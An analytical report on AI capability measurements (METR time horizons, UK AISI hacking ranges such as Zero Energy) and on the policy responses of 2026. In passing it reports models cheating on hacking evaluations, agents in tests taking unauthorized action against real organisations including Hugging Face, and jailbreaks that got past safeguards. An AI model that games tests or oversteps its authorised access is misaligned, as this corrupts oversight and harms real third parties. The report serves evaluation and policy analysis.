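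Naam discusses the objection that some of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as written. If 15 percent of the requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which it can do only on very short tasks. Naam also had to infer METR horizons for the newest models from their scores on other benchmarks. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a thirtyfold gap, and there is good support for the basic complaint that the chart exaggerates how long a real task one can safely hand over.

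It may also exaggerate the pace, but this is less clear. If we use GPT-5's slope again, a rise from 23 to 46 percent in seven months means that the horizon became 3.6 times as long, with a doubling time of just under four months. That is close to METR's own trend. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Agents may be improving at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and if they delegate harder ones as agents improve, the success rate will understate the progress.

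A company's progress can look quite different depending on the definition used. In September 2026, an earlier OpenAI post also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were failing more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours when they worked unaided. Both results can be true because a system may need human help to complete such tasks.

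### A capability threshold for AI research

Anthropic's safety policy contains a capability threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the threshold has two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

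In November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic had just told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

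The evidence can't settle the date, because the central estimate is two and the range extends well below it. Outsiders are also poorly placed to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. NIST's rules prevent this by committing the agency, before anyone knows the score, to publishing it.

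### Proposals to slow automated research

People inside the industry called for limits before most of these measurements were public. They could see agents at work every day, so they had little need for published scores. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post came six weeks after the letter, and METR's report on Anthropic came more than three months after it.

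Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

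At METR's latest doubling time, horizons grow by between a half and three-quarters in 60 to 90 days. The wait would give evaluators time to run several rounds of tests, since METR needs at least a week or two per model. It would not delay progress for long unless testing uncovered a reason to stop.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*. The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for instance by imposing costs smaller rivals cannot afford. It is reasonable to suspect this when the heads of the leading companies ask for regulation together. The suspicion is less reasonable for the employees' letter, and a compulsory wait between models would burden frontier companies most, including Anthropic. Whether smaller developers would suffer depends on how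 the law defined a frontier model.

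## Hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, tests how well AI models can break into computer systems. It estimates time horizons much as METR does, and it places models inside simulated company networks to see how far they get. Models have repeatedly exceeded the institute's trend lines. In December 2026, it reported that two models had taken over a network it had expected to last much longer.

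### Short tasks and cyber ranges

The institute's short tasks are "capture the flag" exercises. A model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, so software can score the result. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. There are 96 in the full suite, and the institute uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Of those 70, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and only eight require an expert with more than ten, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

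As in METR's tests, each task has a length in human time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then fits a curve like METR's, but focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This figure isn't comparable with METR's headline horizons, which are much longer because they use a 50 percent success rate.

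A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both ranges, the model starts with access to one part of the network. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

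The institute reports the average number of steps completed as well as how many attempts reach the end. The share of completed attempts is much more volatile. If a model had the same independent chance *p* of getting through each step, then

chance of finishing The Last Ones = p^32.

If the model succeeded at each step 96.3 percent of the time, it would finish 30 percent of its attempts. At 98.4 percent, it would finish 60 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but a small gain in reliability can still look like a large one to a reader who sees only the share of attempts finished.

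### Why the institute caps computing

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. The number of tokens an agent uses roughly measures how much computing it does. When the institute estimates time horizons, it stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that this fixed limit keeps results comparable over time, and that without it the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon.

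The cap works a little like NIST's strict cut-offs, which kept mugshot searches informative after the easier measures had saturated. Those cut-offs match some real uses, but an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. A range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so at that rate the cap allows about $2 of computing per attempt.

The institute has since measured how much the token cap lowers its estimates. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap to 50 million tokens lifted the 80 percent horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14, though the higher figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Agents need more tokens for longer tasks, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million tokens.

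The cap also hides some of the growth, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. For models released in the year to mid-2026, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Making the trend 60 percent steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that all ten models tested on the short tasks were still improving noticeably at that limit. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving noticeably at the limit of 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of performance against computing instead of a single score. This would help forecasters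 because the low end of the curve covers an amateur with a few dollars and the high end covers a government with a large budget.

### The changing doubling time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first trend in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report estimated that, as of November, the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It described eight months as an upper bound, so progress might have been faster. In early 2023 the best models could not manage ten-minute tasks, but by mid-2025 they could complete some that take a person more than an hour. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In April two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend implied. In May AISI wrote that it was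 unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year if they double every eight months, and 5.9-fold if they double every 4.7 months. The institute did not publish the 4.7-month estimate until May, so an outsider preparing for the spring of 2026 had only the eight-month one.

Different starting dates may explain part of the revision. The November estimate seems to cover models from 2023 onwards, while the February one begins with the first reasoning models in late 2024. If progress sped up then, the November estimate averaged a slow period with a fast one, and the institute recognized the change about a year after it happened.

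The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when the institute left out each model in turn. The estimates for the newest models are less reliable because they depend on very few tasks. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the institute has timed only a few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed it.

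A perfect score on six tasks doesn't show that a model can solve nearly all tasks of that length. A model that could solve 80 percent of all hacking tasks of that length would still solve every task in a random set of six about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). A perfect score also doesn't show the task length at which a model would start to fail, as METR found with the same model.

Cheating makes the horizons harder to interpret. In July 2026 the institute said it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions instead of the intended solution. A real attacker would do the same, so cheating is not obviously a reason to discount the models' ability. But a shortcut can make an eight-hour task much shorter,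 and unless a reviewer notices, the model still gets credit for an eight-hour task.

AISI also compares its trend with METR's results, which imply that 80 percent horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This supports the conclusion that horizons double within months rather than years. But the two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the hacking trend would have been steeper if AISI had allowed more tokens.

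### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. The table gives the institute's published range results from then on.

| Reported | Model | Range | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
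| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, first report | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, updated result | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
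| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The step counts for The Last Ones changed less abruptly. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Someone following the averages could have seen that a complete run was getting closer, but not when it would happen.

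Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-computer part of the range before it could tackle the industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 got stuck there too, according to The Decoder. These early results therefore gave little information about whether either model could attack a control system.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored too close together to rank. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives their success rates on expert-level short tasks as 71.4 and 68.6 percent, respectively. The institute had put Mythos Preview at 73 percent in April, so that model's two scores differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models. More importantly, two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other, which made it less likely that Anthropic had found something its rivals could not match.

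Mythos Preview's improvement between April and May came from a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of a model still in development. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the rise from three to six finishes on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence, because a single success shows that a model can do it. A model can therefore cross a threshold without getting a new name that outsiders would notice.

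In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models or reveal trends. It had already started planning harder ones.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network follows many recommended security practices. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This makes failure much harder to interpret than success, because if every model had failed, the institute could not have been sure whether the models were too weak or the network had no exploitable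 flaw.

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models worked much as security researchers do, testing their guesses by experiment and writing or fixing software when they needed it. AISI described this behaviour as new in its ranges and said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking ability.

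Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model succeeds reliably on this network, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have such a streak only about one time in 20. They are much weaker evidence about other well-secured networks, because every run used the same one. One attempt on each of twelve different networks would have been more informative, though building them would have been far more expensive.

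Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three important limits on the result. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model extra access at the start.

The set-up error is the hardest to assess without repeating the test. It may have saved the models a few hours or opened a route that would otherwise have been closed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error alone did not make the network easy, and the difference between the models would still be real.

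The absence of a security team probably matters a lot, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, which would give a company's staff plenty of time to notice an intruder. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes.

Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring ability, but the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released model. Safeguards offer less protection once a comparable open-weight model exists, because anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards. In summer 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap held, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this estimate whether open-weight models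 would repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

### Irregular's tests of the same models

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of them. FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, CyScenarioBench uses long, multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks.

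| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

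Irregular's results confirm a large improvement between the two models, but success rates roughly doubled instead of going from zero to 100 percent. The results can differ this much because a range is a single long problem that a model must solve completely, so a moderate gain in reliability can turn constant failure into constant success. FrontierCyber has 226 problems of widely varying difficulty, most of them still unsolved. A large and varied set like this is more useful for forecasting because its score can rise gradually.

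The two evaluators' conclusions about hardened targets seem to conflict. AISI's hardened network was compromised in every attempt, while Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The evaluators probably mean different things by "hardened". AISI's Zero Energy is a whole company network, where an attacker can look for one weak connection among many, so it offers more openings than a single product that its maker has secured thoroughly. Irregular nonetheless reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device, although the browser test had one layer of protection turned off.

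The evasion result is especially relevant to Zero Energy. If evasion here means avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at it than its predecessor, and the institute's range did not test that skill because nobody was monitoring it. The gap between the two models might therefore be smaller on a defended version of the range.

Irregular's difficulty labels were predictions made in advance, and they evidently did not match what the models found hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Fithian found a similar problem with human completion times on METR's software tasks. A forecast that assumes models will master the labelled levels from easiest to hardest could easily get the order wrong.

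### A five-month range solved at the first attempt

After the Zero Energy results, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Designing a test involves forecasting, because the designers have to guess what models will be able to do when it is ready. The institute guessed too low even though it could test models before release and had years of its own unpublished results. Readers with only the published scores could hardly have been expected to do better.

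Part of the problem is that building such a test takes five months, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons slightly more than double in that time. A range that is just too hard for current models when work begins will probably be solvable by the time it opens. The institute would have to design for horizons several doublings ahead, but then every current model would fail, and the institute would learn little until one succeeded.

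Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but each model either always succeeded or always failed, which leaves no trend to extend. The result places the crossing somewhere between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra but doesn't show how close the older model was to it.

Models that always succeed still differ in time and cost. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These figures may also be a better guide than the success rate to whether a model is useful in practice. A company checking its own network, or a criminal breaking into someone else's, will compare the model's cost with that of a skilled person, and $168 buys very little of a security consultant's time.

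Other hacking tests are saturating too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, but only 39 percent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, replacing the flaws every few months could keep such a test informative for longer, but scores from different editions would no longer be on the same scale because the problems would differ. Security flaws become less useful for testing once they are public, unlike NIST's 2013 mugshots, which remained a fair test for new face recognition software.

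The institute has said it will add active defenders and monitoring to future ranges, which would make them more realistic as well as harder. Testing is also becoming riskier. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organisations. It has since changed its security arrangements, and the extra precautions may make the next range slower to build.

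## How governments, companies and attackers responded to the hacking results

In 2026, companies and governments responded to the hacking abilities of new AI models within weeks, much faster than lawmakers had responded to face recognition. Attackers took longer, with AI-assisted attacks rising in the autumn. They mostly used cheap open models against familiar weaknesses, quite different from what models did in the hardest tests.

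### Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which let companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase use the model for defensive security work (Fortune, 2026). About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

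Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and said its model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a product's makers. It also published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a model card without selling the model.

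Anthropic does not appear to have had a formal capability threshold for hacking, although its safety policy set thresholds for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Readers of the policy therefore could not have predicted the decision from it. AISI's independent results for the model came out the same month, too late to give outsiders much warning.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI did have a written threshold. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates dangerous hacking ability as High or Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

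- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in hacking capability since February. On August 7 it disclosed that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, then unreleased. It paused development work on Astra outside isolated test environments and tightened protection of its weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to do so.

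The rating combined automated benchmarks with expert-led tests. In one expert-led test, Astra attacked a hardened browser and built a chain of exploits that could run commands on the host computer once the browser opened an HTML file. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

These results are impressive, but the threshold is described in words, so no score can establish whether a model has met it. A browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems, and Irregular found that the same model could not break into fully hardened targets. OpenAI was probably still right to choose the stricter rating, because an unnecessary delay does less harm than releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Someone following the published scores could have guessed that a Critical model was close, but not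 which month it would arrive. AISI's Zero Energy result, which supported the rating, came three months later.

OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks, but in response to an accident. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI paused the training to improve isolation and monitoring. The pause included some of Astra's training, although Astra had not taken part in the break-in. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28.

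OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried eight times would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses software to monitor conversations and limits access. It planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

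### A secret threshold in the US executive order

On June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Its stated reason was that advanced AI strengthens the country but also brings "new national security considerations".

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Under one clause, nothing in the section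 on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing.

This comes closer than any earlier US measure to tying national AI policy to a hacking score. But outsiders cannot see the new benchmark or the threshold, so they cannot forecast when a model will cross it. By contrast, Congress's 97 percent requirement for airport exits and Virginia's 98 percent requirement for police software were public, so anyone could compare them with NIST's results. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train on published tasks and attackers could learn from them. However, NIST publishes its scores while keeping its test photographs secret.

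Reactions differed on whether the order did too much or too little. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praised the benchmark as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the one in President Biden's 2023 order, but regretted that the new order attached no duty to it. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* called the order timid. The legal scholar Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

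### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the publicly available Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, both new models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, which appears in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled Fable 5 to operate as a cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic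 to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

The controls ended on June 30, and access returned the next day. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reported that the fix was a single filter blocking the technique Amazon's researchers had found. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre reviewed the safeguards first.

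Such a small fix supports Anthropic's claim that the problem was narrow. It also suggests the company could have fixed the problem before the government intervened. Anthropic's strongest point was the comparison with GPT-5.5, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If the two models had the same abilities, a consistently applied capability threshold would have covered both or neither.

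This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein thought the government plausibly had the authority, but noted that using American software over the internet had not traditionally counted as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to such remote access. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release under existing rules. The government could respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers.

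### GPT-5.6 and the case against unofficial licensing

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter. At the government's request, it initially limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad release.

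The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Adam Conner argues in an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, that the framework is voluntary in name only because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. He says that Congress never authorized such a system, and that its secrecy would let a president favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.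 He calls for a law that allows temporary restrictions but requires disclosure and lets companies go to court.

Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) presented the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation that the order was an involuntary licensing system, as its writer had said when Trump signed it. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety efforts.

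Another objection is that restrictions on American models may push users towards Chinese ones. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Low prices probably explain much of that rise, so it is weak evidence of the June controls' effect.

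In June and July, two leading developers each waited for official approval before offering a model to everyone, which can fairly be called "de facto licensing." Two cases are too few to show how the government will treat later models, but release dates are now harder to forecast because they depend partly on a secret benchmark and private negotiations.

### Attacks rise in the autumn

On June 22 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a rare joint warning that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). AISI links such warnings to the jumps it measured in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. If that is right, test results directly influenced governments, which rarely happened with face recognition.

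For three months, the clearest effect was on defence. On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the warning, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

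Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements may conflict less than they seem to, because the early November warning accompanied an annual review covering the year to the end of August, and victims often take weeks to discover and report an attack. The November 3 comparison was also with the surge in newly discovered flaws, while the later report concerned old weaknesses.

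Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model plan and run an attack with little human help. Security professionals had built these tools to test their clients' defences. The most prominent was Artex, which was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC said the attacks were cheap because attackers could combine free frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

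None of the weaknesses the attackers found was new. They included forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs, and the NCSC said good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without such tools, but they were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

The NCSC did not say how large the rise was. Some of it could come from better detection, since investigators who have just learned to recognize Artex will find more attacks that use it. A careful attacker using a stronger model might also leave few traces, so attackers could have been exploiting new weaknesses even though these reports mention none.

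### How far open models lag

AISI estimated in July that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. It matched each open model to the older closed model with the closest scores and counted the months between their release dates.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
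| Cost of a range attempt (about $85 for either Opus model) | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

The estimate from the short tasks is more reliable because there are many more of them. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI had also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle, since DeepSeek's model refused some tasks but complied after a few repeated requests.

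AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Project Glasswing was also meant to let defenders fix flaws first. The record number of patches suggests that they used at least part of that time.

### Whether this was the wave the tests foretold

Attacks rose from September, which fits the timing of the tests surprisingly well. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and with a lag of four to seven months, an equally capable open model would appear between August and November. A forecaster who added that lag to the April results would, though probably for the wrong reason, have predicted roughly the right date for the rise in attacks.

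Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to find unknown flaws and complete long attacks. The NCSC saw attackers doing something simpler, searching for forgotten keys, which does not require Mythos-level ability. The open models that AISI had tested by July performed like closed models from November 2025 to February 2026. Stronger open models may have come out by September, and the NCSC did not name the ones attackers used.

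Cost and convenience probably mattered more. If a successful break-in is worth V to an attacker, an attempt is worth making when

p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success and c is the cost. Suppose a break-in is worth $1,000. At $85 an attempt, more than 8.5 percent of attempts must succeed. At $1.19, success in about one attempt in 800 is enough. The formula leaves out the attacker's own time and the risk of arrest, but it shows why a weak model can be useful to someone who attacks thousands of organisations. Like the detective who can discard most of a list of faces, such an attacker can tolerate a very high failure rate.

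The autumn attacks were therefore mostly different from those the hardest tests had suggested. The published results included a better clue in AISI's July figures, which showed, two months before the rise began, that an open model could solve some of the same tasks as Opus 4.5 for about a forty-fifth of the price. A reader who looked only at the longest attack a model could complete would have missed this.

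The early effect of the frontier abilities seems to have been on defence, through the surge in patches. Anthropic's restricted release may have helped by giving defenders access first, though nobody can tell how attackers would have used the model if it had been available to everyone. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that a preoccupation with access to the most powerful models can distract from basic security and from the software built around a model, and events so far support this warning.

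### The NCSC's forecasts up to 2028

The NCSC has been forecasting AI's effect on cyberattacks since before models could do much hacking. Its forecasts draw on classified intelligence, industry advice and published research.

| Forecast made | What the NCSC expected | Events by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | The marked rise began about eight months after this period ended |
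| May 2025 | By 2027, AI would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities | Attackers were doing this by autumn 2026 |
| June 2026 | By 2028, attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | This appears to have begun already |

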